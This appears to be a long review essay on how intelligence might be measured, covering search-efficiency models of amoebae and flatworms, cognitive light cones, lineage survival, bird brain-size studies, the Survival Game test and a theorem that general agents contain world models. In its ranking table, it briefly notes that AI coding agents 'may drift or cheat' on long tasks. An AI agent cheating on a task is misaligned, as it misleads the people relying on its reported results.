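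Chis-Ciure and Levin's first biological model is of *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that follows gradients of a signalling chemical. The amoeba is ten micrometres long and has to travel 100 micrometres to a patch of nutrients. They estimate the time for a random search as L²/D, where L is the distance and D describes how fast an undirected amoeba wanders. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres a minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They take the directed journey to last about 100 seconds, which makes the amoeba 150 to 200 times faster than a random search and gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30.

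They note that another common formula halves the time for a random search and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. K depends more on the time for the directed journey. They also report that the amoeba extends a three-micrometre foot about every 15 seconds. If each extension moved the whole cell forward by three micrometres, the journey would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5, so the amoeba would still be about 35 times faster than a random search.

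The second model is based on experiments that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019. They kept *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head, in a solution of barium chloride, which disrupts the electrical activity of its cells. About 83 percent of the worms lost their heads within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had new heads that tolerated barium. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 listed gene sequences had become either more active or less active.

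Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm needed to change the activity of a particular set of ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such sets. They imagine 100,000 stem cells that each try one set every 30 hours. Trying every set would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, far longer than the age of the universe. The worm took 37 days, so K is about 21, a gain of about a sextillion-fold. (One sentence in the paper describes the gain as ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match this calculation.)

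### What the baseline contributes

Chis-Ciure and Levin call ten genes a very conservative assumption, because many more changed their activity. The model is conservative in one respect, because its random search is already narrowed to 2,700 genes. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the changes in gene activity the worm needed. Many could be side effects of growing a new head. The same calculation with fewer genes gives very different results.

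| Genes that must change together | Time for a random search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

The worm took 37 days in every row. If two genes were enough, it did hardly better than chance.

The model also rests on the assumption that nine correct changes out of ten don't help. Suppose instead that each correct change helps a little and that cells can pass on a change that helps. The 100,000 stem cells could then try all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour round and keep the best. Ten rounds would take 12.5 days, a third of the time the worm needed. Few people would call this searcher brilliant, although it isn't strictly random, because it has to detect when a change helps.

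There is better evidence that the worm's response was well directed. Many of the genes that changed control electrical activity. One channel, TRPM, was newly active, and the worms lost their resistance to barium when researchers blocked it. But the worm might have inherited a general response to electrical disturbances, even if its ancestors never encountered barium. Chollet would count such a response as built-in knowledge, like the chess knowledge that engineers gave Deep Blue.

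After 30 days in fresh water, the worms lost their tolerance to barium, and a second dose destroyed their heads within a day. Chis-Ciure and Levin cite this as evidence that the adaptation wasn't a permanent genetic change. Faster recovery after the second dose would suggest that the worms had kept some of what they found the first time.

The amoeba model has a different weakness. The time for a random search grows with the square of the distance, while the time for a directed journey grows only in proportion to it. If the nutrients were ten times as far away, K would rise by 1, to about 3.2, although the amoeba would be no more intelligent. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that comparison with a random search corrects for the difficulty of the task, but in this case K still rises with the length of the trip.

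Almost any directed process beats random search. Suppose an iron filing reaches a magnet in 0.1 seconds, and shaking the table at random would take 1,000 seconds to bring it there. The filing's K would be 4, higher than the amoeba's, though James used the filing as an example of something without a mind. One could reasonably count the magnet's pull as part of the problem instead. The pull would then act on the random searcher too, and K would be about zero. K therefore depends on which forces the examiner assigns to the agent and which to its surroundings.

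Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random search. In their example of a brain circuit with 10,000 neurons, an examiner could have the random search vary connection strengths, firing rates or entire sequences of signals. Each choice changes the number of possibilities by orders of magnitude.

They also answer the objection that organisms obviously outperform a random search. They say K measures the advantage, so researchers can compare organisms and find out if they were wrong. This works best when two agents do the same task. If a normal amoeba needs 100 seconds and a mutant needs 1,000, their K values differ by 1 whichever formula the examiner uses for the random search. But the random search then cancels out, so the two times alone would be enough for the comparison. Comparing an amoeba with a flatworm does require the baseline, and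 the difference between their K values of 2 and 21 comes mostly from modelling choices.

An examiner could test the amoeba against stronger competitors, such as a mutant that can't sense the gradient or a simulated cell that follows a single rule. It would also help to add an obstacle, because Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as reaching preferred goals despite unforeseen obstacles, and their model amoeba doesn't meet any.

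### Large goals and good searches

The light cone measures the size of a goal, while search efficiency (K) measures how little effort a system needs to reach one, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone who spends 30 years trying to end world hunger by methods that work no better than chance has a very large cone and a K of zero. A dog that goes straight to a bone in the next room has a small cone and a fairly high K. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey of how researchers use the idea of a goal, also treats far-sightedness and competence separately.

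Levin's definitions of the cognitive light cone differ on how much skill it requires. In 2019 he counted events that a system tries to regulate, and mentioned people who worry about the Sun's eventual fate and work towards distant space travel. In 2025, he and Chis-Ciure defined the cone by the goals that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. Nobody can reliably protect humanity from the death of the Sun, so that goal falls outside the later definition. The later definition is much closer to the long-term goal criterion, under which ambition alone doesn't count.

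Measuring how far a goal extends in time is also hard, because a system can operate for decades without having a distant goal. A thermostat can keep a house warm for 20 years by repeatedly correcting the present temperature. Levin says that healthy cells have a time horizon of decades because they maintain a body for up to a century, but cells that replace worn-out tissue might only be making repeated corrections, as the thermostat does.

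Chis-Ciure and Levin use physical delays to estimate how far ahead an amoeba and a flatworm look. For the amoeba, they use the third of a second that the signalling chemical takes to spread across the cell, which they count as about one step. For the flatworm, they use the roughly six hours that one phase of a stem cell's division cycle lasts, or about 22,000 one-second steps. They describe these figures as educated guesses. A delay is doubtful evidence of foresight, because processes that involve no planning, such as water boiling in a kettle, also take time.

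Even if the six-hour figure is right, the flatworm took 37 days to finish its head, about 150 times as long. A system may therefore reach a distant goal without looking that far ahead, by repeatedly correcting whatever is wrong now. This counts as success under the long-term goal criterion. A test of planning would need a task in which always making the correction that looks best at the moment keeps the system from reaching the goal.

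### Who decides what the goal is

All these measures require someone to say what the goal is. Richard Sutton addressed this problem in a 2016 essay, *The Definition of Intelligence*, and later disputed in his interview with Patel that predicting text is a real goal. According to Matuschak, Sutton used Dennett's view that whether something has a goal depends on the observer to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition, which doesn't explain how to tell.

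Sutton's example is a thermostat. Someone who lives in the house can best understand it as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature. This explains why the heating comes on when a window is open, without any knowledge of the wiring. A technician repairing the thermostat does better to think about switches and circuits. In a journal version of the argument, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) defines a goal-achieving system as one that is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

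On this definition, a thermostat has a goal from the resident's point of view but may have none from the technician's. It still isn't very intelligent, because it achieves its goal with little computation, comparing two temperatures and operating one switch. It also does poorly on James's test. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, while a cold resident might light a fire or visit a neighbour. Levin counts the thermostat's goal as the simplest kind and places more flexible systems further along the same scale.

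The difficulty with Sutton's answer is that usefulness depends on what the observer knows. If biologists discovered every detail of how an amoeba moves, they might no longer need to mention its goals, and the amoeba would seem to lose them without changing. A defender could reply that the goal would remain a useful shortcut even for someone who knows the mechanism, as it is for a heating technician setting the temperature at home. But then "has a goal" only means that the description is convenient. Biologists also find it useful to describe genes as selfish, but few conclude that genes want anything.

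Researchers can make usefulness less subjective by testing which description predicts better after they interfere with the system. Suppose a description in terms of goals gives a probability of 0.8 that the frog will use its other foot after the amputation, and a description in terms of triggers gives 0.1. If the frog uses the other foot in seven trials out of ten, the total penalty under the log score is 9.2 bits for the first description and 23.7 for the second. The description in terms of goals is then more useful, at least until someone proposes a better mechanism.

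The same method could help to decide which of two goals an animal has. A squirrel that buries a nut may be trying to have food in February, or just to get the nut into the ground. The squirrel's light cone would span months in the first case and seconds in the second. To test this, an examiner could dig up the nut and take it while the squirrel watched. A squirrel that wanted food for winter should then hide more nuts or choose a safer place, while one that only wanted to bury the nut should carry on as before.

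In flatworms, researchers have come close to observing the goal itself. Normal worms have an electrical pattern across the body that corresponds to one head. When researchers changed this pattern with a drug, the worms still looked normal, with one head. But after being cut, they regrew with two heads, and did so again when cut later. The pattern predicted what the worm would build after an injury, even when it didn't match the worm's current body. This is much better evidence of a stored target than growth stopping, because researchers changed the pattern and the outcome changed with it.

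### Critics of cell cognition

Chis-Ciure and Levin cite the two-headed worms in their reply to the philosopher Fred Adams. In 2018 Adams argued that biologists who attribute learning, memory and decisions to cells use these words too loosely. In his view, real cognition requires internal states that represent things and can misrepresent them, as well as the ability to think of one thing under different descriptions. For example, a man may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet his neighbour, because he doesn't know they are the same person.

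Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the worm's electrical pattern represents a body that doesn't yet exist, and that growing tissue can make errors about such patterns. The first point is fairly strong, but the second is weaker because a two-headed pattern may just be an unusual setting, like 30 degrees on a thermostat, rather than an error. The experiments also don't show that a worm can think of the same thing in two ways. The worm has a goal in the engineer's sense, which is all that Levin claimed in 2019, but it doesn't meet Adams's standard for cognition.

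Another philosopher, Carrie Figdor, objected in 2022 to attributing the same mental abilities to distantly related organisms without considering how each one evolved. Different traits can do similar jobs. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that their method makes researchers specify the moves each organism actually makes, the resources it uses and the limits it faces. This makes the claims more precise, but if an amoeba and a crow both had a K of 2, it wouldn't follow that they shared an ability.

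In 2021, Loy and colleagues reviewed the experimental evidence that single-celled organisms learn by association, as an animal does when it comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. They found that the claims had clear limitations and that some results had failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult and welcome the corrections. They also argue that there is no clear border between simple learning and cognition, which may be true but doesn't resolve the failed replications. Their two models avoid this problem because neither depends on associative learning.

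They concede that K doesn't by itself amount to cognition in the demanding sense, and end by challenging critics to say what else cognition could be. A critic could accept their figures and answer that cognition is one way of searching efficiently and inherited chemistry is another. K would be the same for both, because it measures only the resources used in the search.

### Light cones for machines

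Pezzulo and Levin extend the light cone and James's criterion to machines. They think some AI systems and robots can already qualify as flexible problem-solvers, and even simple programs might. One of their examples is a sorting program in which many small agents put a list in order. Such a program may work around a defective part, even though nobody programmed it to. A loop that goes through a list one number at a time probably lacks this flexibility. But they recommend testing programs instead of judging them by their code, since unexpected abilities may appear.

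They still consider the flexibility of living things "largely unparalleled in current AI systems". An organism has to keep itself alive, choose its own goals and cope when its parts change. Tadpoles, for example, cope when researchers give them eyes on their tails. The eyes connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpoles can still learn from what they see. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives research money from a company that wants to develop AI inspired by biology, so he has an interest in the comparison.

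The claim has become harder to defend on some points since February. In September GPT-6 Astra worked out the unstated goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games and reached them in fewer actions than people needed. But Astra didn't choose to play, and nothing in the games damaged its parts. Pezzulo and Levin want intelligence to include finding new problems as well as solving given ones, and neither those games nor METR's tasks measure whether a system can find new problems.

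A machine's light cone also depends on the software around it. A language model can describe the death of the Sun, but Levin's definition requires it to measure and try to regulate something, and a model on its own regulates nothing. With the right software, it can manage a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. If that software deleted the model's notes every night, the same model's goals could hardly extend beyond the day.

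Tests of goal drift measure whether an agent keeps its goal under pressure, but James's test would also require taking away the agent's usual means of reaching that goal. An examiner could disable one of the agent's tools halfway through a long task, as the physiologists amputated the frog's foot, and count how often the agent finishes the task another way.

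## Survival of lineages as a measure of intelligence

Somebody chose the problem in every test described so far, just as the physiologists chose how to obstruct the frog. Living things also face one test that nobody designed, because they have to leave descendants before they die.

The best argument for measuring intelligence by lineage survival is that survival tests a lineage on a wider range of problems than any examiner could set. Over millions of years, a lineage has to cope with droughts, diseases, new predators and sometimes an asteroid. The same measure also applies to bacteria and people, and neither needs instructions. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, adds that a species has to survive before it can succeed at anything else, and that counting years of survival doesn't favour large brains, whereas counting inventions would.

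### The bacteria objection

As Legg and Hutter warned, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth by this measure. Klotz cites estimates that cyanobacteria have existed for 2.7 to 3.5 billion years and that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than any other kind of life except plants. A bacterium that divided every half hour would have 281 trillion descendants after a day if they all survived.

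A defender of the measure could accept this ranking and say that people overrate their own kind of intelligence. But the measure would still be useless for most comparisons people want to make. For example, it couldn't show whether a crow is cleverer than a pigeon, because both lineages are still alive.

Another reply is that survival should count for more where it is harder. Klotz reports that some sulphur bacteria hardly changed their shape in 2.3 billion years, and suggests that their surroundings were extremely stable. Surviving there for a long time is a bit like scoring well in Legg and Hutter's environment that gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. Weighting survival by difficulty is reasonable, but somebody would have to judge how difficult each environment was, so the test would no longer be free of examiners.

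### Horseshoe crabs and people

Klotz treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system behaves in a particular situation, and he doesn't claim that bacteria are more intelligent than people. He uses persistence to ask whether general intelligence, meaning flexible thinking about many kinds of problem, is as valuable as people assume. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years and sharks for over 400 million, without anything like general intelligence.

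The comparison is between one species and whole groups of species. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that a mammal species lasts between one and a few million years, and that a marine invertebrate species lasts perhaps five to ten million. If these figures hold for horseshoe crabs, a horseshoe crab species typically lasts two to ten times as long as a mammal species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about a tenth to a third of the normal span of a mammal species.

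The ages also depend on where the count starts. All known life has a common ancestor, so a person's line of descent is as old as a horseshoe crab's. Palaeontologists count horseshoe crabs from 450 million years ago because animals of that age already had much the same body, but they count humans from the appearance of our species. Klotz's comparison therefore partly measures how long a lineage has kept its shape rather than how long it has survived.

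Klotz also chose groups that he knew had survived. Trilobites had no general intelligence either, and they died out after about 270 million years. He concedes this bias, but replies that some lineages without general intelligence have lasted extraordinarily long and no generally intelligent one has. This would be a good reply if there had been many intelligent lineages. If each of 1,000 simple lineages has a 1 percent chance of lasting 400 million years, about ten of them will. A single intelligent lineage with a 5 percent chance would be five times as likely as any one of them to last that long, but it would still probably die out sooner.

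Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and we don't know how much longer they will last. If mammal species have the same small chance of extinction every year and last a million years on average, 74 percent of them will survive their first 300,000 years. Humanity's survival so far is therefore ordinary, and is weak evidence about the value of intelligence.

Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. He mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. He thinks even an AI with the right goals could create such dangers, because any great power to change the world can exceed the power to predict the consequences. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence against this. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1 percent a year throughout, a thousand times the average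 rate in the example above, humanity would still have had a 92 percent chance of surviving.

On the other hand, only an intelligent species could deliberately stop an asteroid. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view but considers it speculative. It has become a little less speculative since 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, and suggests that it might be negative. The conclusion is easier to defend than the suggestion, because nobody knows whether people will learn to prevent disasters faster than they learn to cause them.

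### Brain size and death rates

To find out whether intelligence helps animals survive, biologists have to measure the two separately. If "intelligent" meant "good at surviving", no observation could show that intelligence was useless or harmful. Most researchers therefore use brain size as a rough substitute for intelligence, and compare each species' brain size with that expected for its body.

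Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, tested the cognitive buffer hypothesis that large brains protect animals from danger by making their behaviour more flexible. They collected yearly death rates of wild adult birds from published studies of 303 populations of 224 species in polar, temperate and tropical regions. They had no brain measurements for 40 species, so they used the average for the same genus. They also accounted for the tendency of related species, and of birds in the same region, to have similar death rates.

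Bird species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates. Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) compares birds that each weigh about a pound. Some cockatoos have brains of about half an ounce, and 6 to 12 percent of them die each year. Willow ptarmigans and spruce grouse have brains of around a tenth of an ounce, and their yearly death rates are about 35 and 50 percent, respectively. At a yearly death rate of 10 percent, 59 percent of adults survive five years, compared with 3 percent at a rate of 50 percent.

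Comparing these three birds overstates how much the brain alone could explain, since a cockatoo and a grouse also differ in diet, climate and predators. Sol and his co-authors told the Gazette that they had no unambiguous proof that birds changed their behaviour in response to climate change, food shortages or loss of shelter. Without such evidence, the study shows a correlation between large brains and long lives, but not that clever behaviour causes it.

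Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found the same pattern in the maximum lifespans of 384 species. *Long life evolves in large brained bird lineages* sets out the opposite causal explanation, that a slow, long life came first and allowed larger brains to evolve. A bird that will live for 30 years has more time to use what it learns, so it benefits more from a large brain than a bird that will probably die within two.

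An experiment can separate these explanations better than a survey. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* compared how long guppies from lines bred for large or small brains survived when exposed to predators. Large-brained females survived 13.5 percent longer on average than small-brained females, while brain size made no clear difference for males. Because the fish were bred for brain size, their large brains weren't merely a result of their species living long. The effect was modest, and the statistical evidence that males and females differed was weak.

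The benefit may also depend on danger. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* describes a study of 486 small birds over two winters in Finland. Birds with larger heads were better at avoiding pygmy owls, but only when the risk from the owls was high. The researchers note that the larger-headed birds may simply have been better at finding food, and so in better condition.

### From long lives to lasting lineages

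A trait can help individuals survive and still make their species more likely to die out. For example, a parrot population might lose 10 percent of its adults each year and replace them with young birds, while a grouse population loses and replaces 50 percent. A new disease then kills another 10 percent of the adults in each population a year. If both species can at most double the number of young they raise, the parrots can replace 20 percent a year, just enough to match their losses, while the grouse can replace 100 percent, far more than the 60 percent they lose.

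Large-brained mammals face a similar problem because they tend to grow up slowly. Klotz cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues that found mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction. The paper *phylopath*, which introduces software for separating direct and indirect effects, reached the same result with the same data. Mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and these traits accounted for the higher risk. The paper found no strong evidence that large brains raised the risk in any other way, so a clever animal that bred quickly might not be at greater risk.

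Evidence from actual extinctions suggests the opposite. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed rapidly and human hunters spread across the world. Because brains don't fossilise, they estimated brain size from the space inside the skull. Survivors had brains 53 percent larger than those of extinct mammals of similar body size, after an adjustment for differences between broad groups such as primates and carnivores. For example, elephants outlived the American mastodon, which had a relatively small brain.

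The difference shrank to 14 percent when Dembitzer and colleagues took the whole family tree into account. Many of the extinct species came from a few groups with small brains, such as the giant ground sloths and the armoured glyptodonts of South America. These groups shared other weaknesses, including a lack of experience with human hunters. Brain size still improved predictions of which species died out, although body size mattered more. These results are a serious problem for Klotz, who reports the extinction risk of living mammals but not this study.

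Klotz relies more on the mass extinctions. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago eliminated about 76 percent of species. Small bodies, varied diets and life in burrows or water helped animals survive it, and Klotz finds it revealing that researchers don't list intelligence among these factors. But they may have left it out because they couldn't test it, since fossils that preserve the shape of a brain are much rarer than teeth and shells. *Whence the birds*, a review of bird evolution, also mentions research that links the distinctive brains of modern birds to their survival of this extinction. The fossil record therefore doesn't show whether intelligence helps animals survive a catastrophe.

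Some evidence also suggests that large brains can make up for slow breeding. *Slowly but Surely* reports that young primates in larger-brained species take longer to grow up but survive better, and that these species have more stable populations, which reduces their risk of extinction. By contrast, *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* links larger brains to longer lives but notes that longer-lived species are more often under threat. Trapping adult parrots for the pet trade can easily cancel the benefit of a long life.

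### When a brain is worth its cost

These mixed results make sense under the environmental complexity thesis of Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher who raised the dark-room problem. The thesis is that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. In a simple environment, a brain helps much less but still uses energy. Klotz notes that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Per gram, it uses about 12 times as much energy as the rest of the body.

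A simple calculation shows when flexibility is worth the extra food a larger brain uses. Suppose food is either in the trees or on the ground, depending on the season. An animal with a fixed habit always searches the trees, while a flexible animal uses signs to pick the right place 90 percent of the time. The flexible animal's larger brain uses a tenth of a season's food, leaving it with 0.8 seasons' worth on average.

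| Share of seasons with food in the trees | Fixed habit | Flexible, signs right 90% of the time | Flexible, signs right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The flexible animal does better if the food moves often, and worse if the food is nearly always in the trees. The last column shows that if the signs are hardly better than a coin toss, the fixed habit does better even when the food moves all the time. Even if prediction is as fundamental to life as Agüera y Arcas claims, a large brain is only worth having where there is something to predict and a reliable way to predict it.

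In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) tested part of this idea on more than 1,200 species, using satellite data to estimate how much the productivity of each bird's environment varied over time. Species in more variable environments were more likely to have relatively large brains. Reconstructions of the birds' evolution fit the idea that larger brains evolved after species moved into more seasonal regions, though Sayol and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the species already had larger brains when they arrived.

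Klotz uses Godfrey-Smith's work to argue that general intelligence is wasteful in stable surroundings. He is probably right, but this weakens his comparison with horseshoe crabs. If a brain's usefulness depends on the environment, the success of an animal with a simple nervous system on the sea floor is weak evidence of how useful a brain is to a crow or a person.

### The Survival Game

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned natural selection into a test called the Survival Game. They imagine the members of a species queuing outside a room and going in one at a time to answer a question. A member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member answers correctly and survives.

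Passing depends heavily on how many members are in the queue. Suppose a simple species has 10,000 members, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering correctly, and a clever species has 20 members, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The simple species is almost certain to pass, while the clever one has an 88 percent chance. Numbers can make up for a lack of intelligence, as in the bacteria objection.

Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by counting failures instead of recording who passes. With long enough queues, the clever species would fail an average of nine times before a success, and the simple one 999 times. The failure count is a much better measure of ability, but it no longer uses survival as the criterion, and it ranks the species more likely to die out as the more intelligent one.

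The game sorts systems into three levels by how quickly large numbers of failures become rare. Zhan and colleagues fit a power law in which the chance of x failures is proportional to 1/x^α, where α is the decay rate.

| Decay rate | Level | Average number of failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | Limited | infinite | infinite |
| above 2, up to 3 | Capable | finite | infinite |
| above 3 | Autonomous | finite | finite |

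If the decay rate is 1.7, roughly the best result for image search, cases with 100 to 1,000 failures add twice as much to the average as cases with 10 to 100, cases with 1,000 to 10,000 add twice as much again, and so on, so the average grows without limit. At a rate of 2.5, each range adds only a third as much as the one before, so the average stays finite. The variance, which depends on the squares of the failure counts, still grows without limit. Zhan and colleagues say that a system at the Autonomous level can be left to find answers by itself because it rarely needs a huge number of attempts.

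For recognising handwritten digits, a very simple program was at the Limited level, a basic neural network was at the Capable level and a network designed for images came close to the Autonomous level. On harder tasks, including image recognition, web search, recommendations and writing, nearly all systems were at the Limited level. Language models came closest to the next level in programming and competition mathematics. Zhan and colleagues attribute the low levels to a feature of human tasks: a small change to a question can require a completely different answer, so memorised answers don't help.

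The average number of failures can't literally be infinite when a program is guessing a digit. There are only ten digits, so it can make at most nine wrong guesses, and a program that guesses blindly will average 4.5. Zhan and colleagues say that they treat the number of failures in trying every possibility as infinite, which is sensible for a monkey trying to type Shakespeare but not for ten digits. For language models, they fitted the decay rate to cases with 10 to 100 failures and found that the points scattered above 100. Whether an average is infinite depends on the very large failure counts, where their data are weakest.

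In their experiments, Zhan and colleagues had each model rank the possible answers once, and counted every answer ranked above the reference answer as a failure. No system actually tried again or died. For written text, the reference answer was the next word a person had used. If the person wrote "large" and the model ranked "big", "huge" and "vast" higher, that counted as three failures, although any of these words might have been acceptable. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before a particular answer rises in proportion to the number before any acceptable one, but say they haven't yet verified this.

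The writing test measures prediction, because it is almost the same as Shannon's guessing game, with a model in place of the person and words in place of letters. The digit test measures success at a task. The original idea, in which a system keeps trying until it succeeds, would also measure task success, with a penalty for each mistake. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that idea, because a player really acts, sees the result and tries something else.

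Zhan and colleagues forecast that a language model would need 10²⁶ parameters to reach the Autonomous level on general text, and estimate that it would take 70 years of progress in computer chips to make such a model possible. They obtained the parameter count by extending a straight line from Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The largest of these is 144 times the size of the smallest, but the forecast model is more than a thousand trillion times the size of the 72-billion-parameter model. Some of the points already deviate from the line in a way that would make the level even harder to reach by size alone.

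However, the forecast assumes that size is what matters, and it is about guessing a person's exact next word, which gives little indication of whether a model can do a job. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, which should have been decades away by the forecast's standard of reliable trial and error.

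### Being selected and pursuing a goal

Nobody in the imaginary queue has to be trying to save the species, and the same is true of real selection. Suppose a drug kills every bacterium in a population of a billion except the one in ten million that carry a protective mutation. The 100 survivors multiply, and the population recovers. The lineage has overcome a deadly obstacle, although no bacterium changed its behavior because of the drug.

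A single bacterium swimming towards sugar does correct its own course during its life. Its cognitive light cone is hardly larger than its body, while its lineage may be billions of years old. We therefore can't infer the size of any goal from the age of the lineage.

Selection doesn't reliably steer a population towards the survival of its lineage, although one could argue that the population passes William James's test because it can reach the same end by different means. One strain may pump the drug out of its cells and another may break it down, but the mutations arise whether or not they help. Selection can favour a trait that helps individuals compete with one another while making extinction more likely. Klotz suggests the huge antlers of the Irish elk may have been such a trait. If the lineage had the goal of surviving, selection should have worked against antlers like these.

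Selection can also produce animals that pursue goals, but the goal may differ from the result that selection favoured. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. Turtles that did this survived more often, so the behaviour spread. Near a town, the hatchlings crawl inland towards the street lamps. Someone who knew only the lineage's history would say that the hatchlings were trying to reach the water, but moving a lamp would show that they were following the light.

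People can even pursue goals that end their own lineage. A couple might decide to have no children and spend 40 years building up a public library. If they kept the library going through fires and budget cuts, they would do very well on the long-term goal criterion, but their lineage would end with them.

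## Where the criteria agree and where they conflict

The prediction, task and long-term goal criteria can give conflicting results for the same system, just as lineage survival and the long-term goal criterion do for the couple with the library. The table below ranks six systems on each of the three. The prediction ranks are for predicting text, because researchers have tested people and machines on the same passages. The other ranks are judgements based on what each system can do, and some are open to dispute.

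| System | Predicting text | Range of tasks | Long-term goals | Changes places with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | 1st: beats people at guessing the next token | 3rd: answers many questions, if someone presents them as text to continue | 6th: has no goal to keep | all five others |
| AI coding agent | 2nd: contains a text predictor, but later training makes it less accurate on ordinary text | 2nd: writes and repairs programs and does some office work | 2nd: works towards a goal for hours or days, but may drift or cheat | text predictor, person |
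| Person | 3rd: loses to small language models | 1st: can learn most jobs, including physical ones | 1st: pursues goals for decades and changes methods | text predictor, coding agent |
| Chess engine | joint 4th: predicts no text | 5th: plays one game, better than anyone | 3rd: pursues checkmate for hours against an opponent | text predictor, bacterium |
| Bacterium | joint 4th: predicts no text | 4th: finds food, repairs itself and divides | 4th: follows food from moment to moment, and can switch to another sugar | text predictor, chess engine |
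| Thermostat | joint 4th: predicts no text | 6th: does one easy job | 5th: holds a temperature for years, but by only one means | text predictor |

In seven of the 15 possible pairs of systems, one system ranks above the other in one column and below it in another. Five of these pairs include the text predictor, which falls from first place to last. It ranks below even a thermostat at long-term goals because it has no goal.

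The other eight pairs have the same order in every column. For instance, the person and the coding agent always rank above the chess engine, the bacterium and the thermostat. But testing only chess instead of a range of tasks would put the engine first, and measuring only how long a system keeps a goal might put the thermostat above the bacterium.

### Why general agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of the world. Such an agent's success at tasks is therefore evidence that it can predict. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to it. For a machine like that, success at tasks would be little evidence of an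 ability to predict.

A world model here means the probability of each possible next state of the world, given the present state and the agent's action. The world in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state the world is in, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem is that an observer can then work out every probability p in the world from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

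√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. An examiner gives it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than six times. Blue has a 65 percent chance of success and red has 35 percent, so the best possible robot presses blue. If the examiner raises the threshold from six to seven, red's chance rises to 62 percent and the robot switches to red. An examiner who didn't know how often the door opens could infer from the switch at seven that the rate is about 70 percent. By repeating the test for every state and action, the examiner could build a complete world model without looking inside the robot.

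Longer goals require a more accurate model because luck evens out over many attempts. Suppose a second robot acts as if the door opened on only 60 percent of pushes. With ten pushes, it switches to red one number too early, choosing an option with a 35 percent chance of success over one with a 65 percent chance. With 100 pushes, it switches to red at 60, choosing a 2 percent chance over a 98 percent chance. A robot that succeeds at the long goal must therefore have the probability nearly right.

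The formula shows the same effect. Each push takes two steps and the button takes one, so 10 pushes make a goal of depth 21 and 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. At a probability of 0.7, increasing the pushes from 10 to 100 lowers the maximum error from 0.145 to 0.046 for a perfect agent, and from 0.205 to 0.065 for an agent whose chance of success is half the best possible.

An agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 attempts, the maximum error at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the event's probability. The agent could therefore treat a rare but serious event, such as an explosion, as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

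Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, although the world was tiny.

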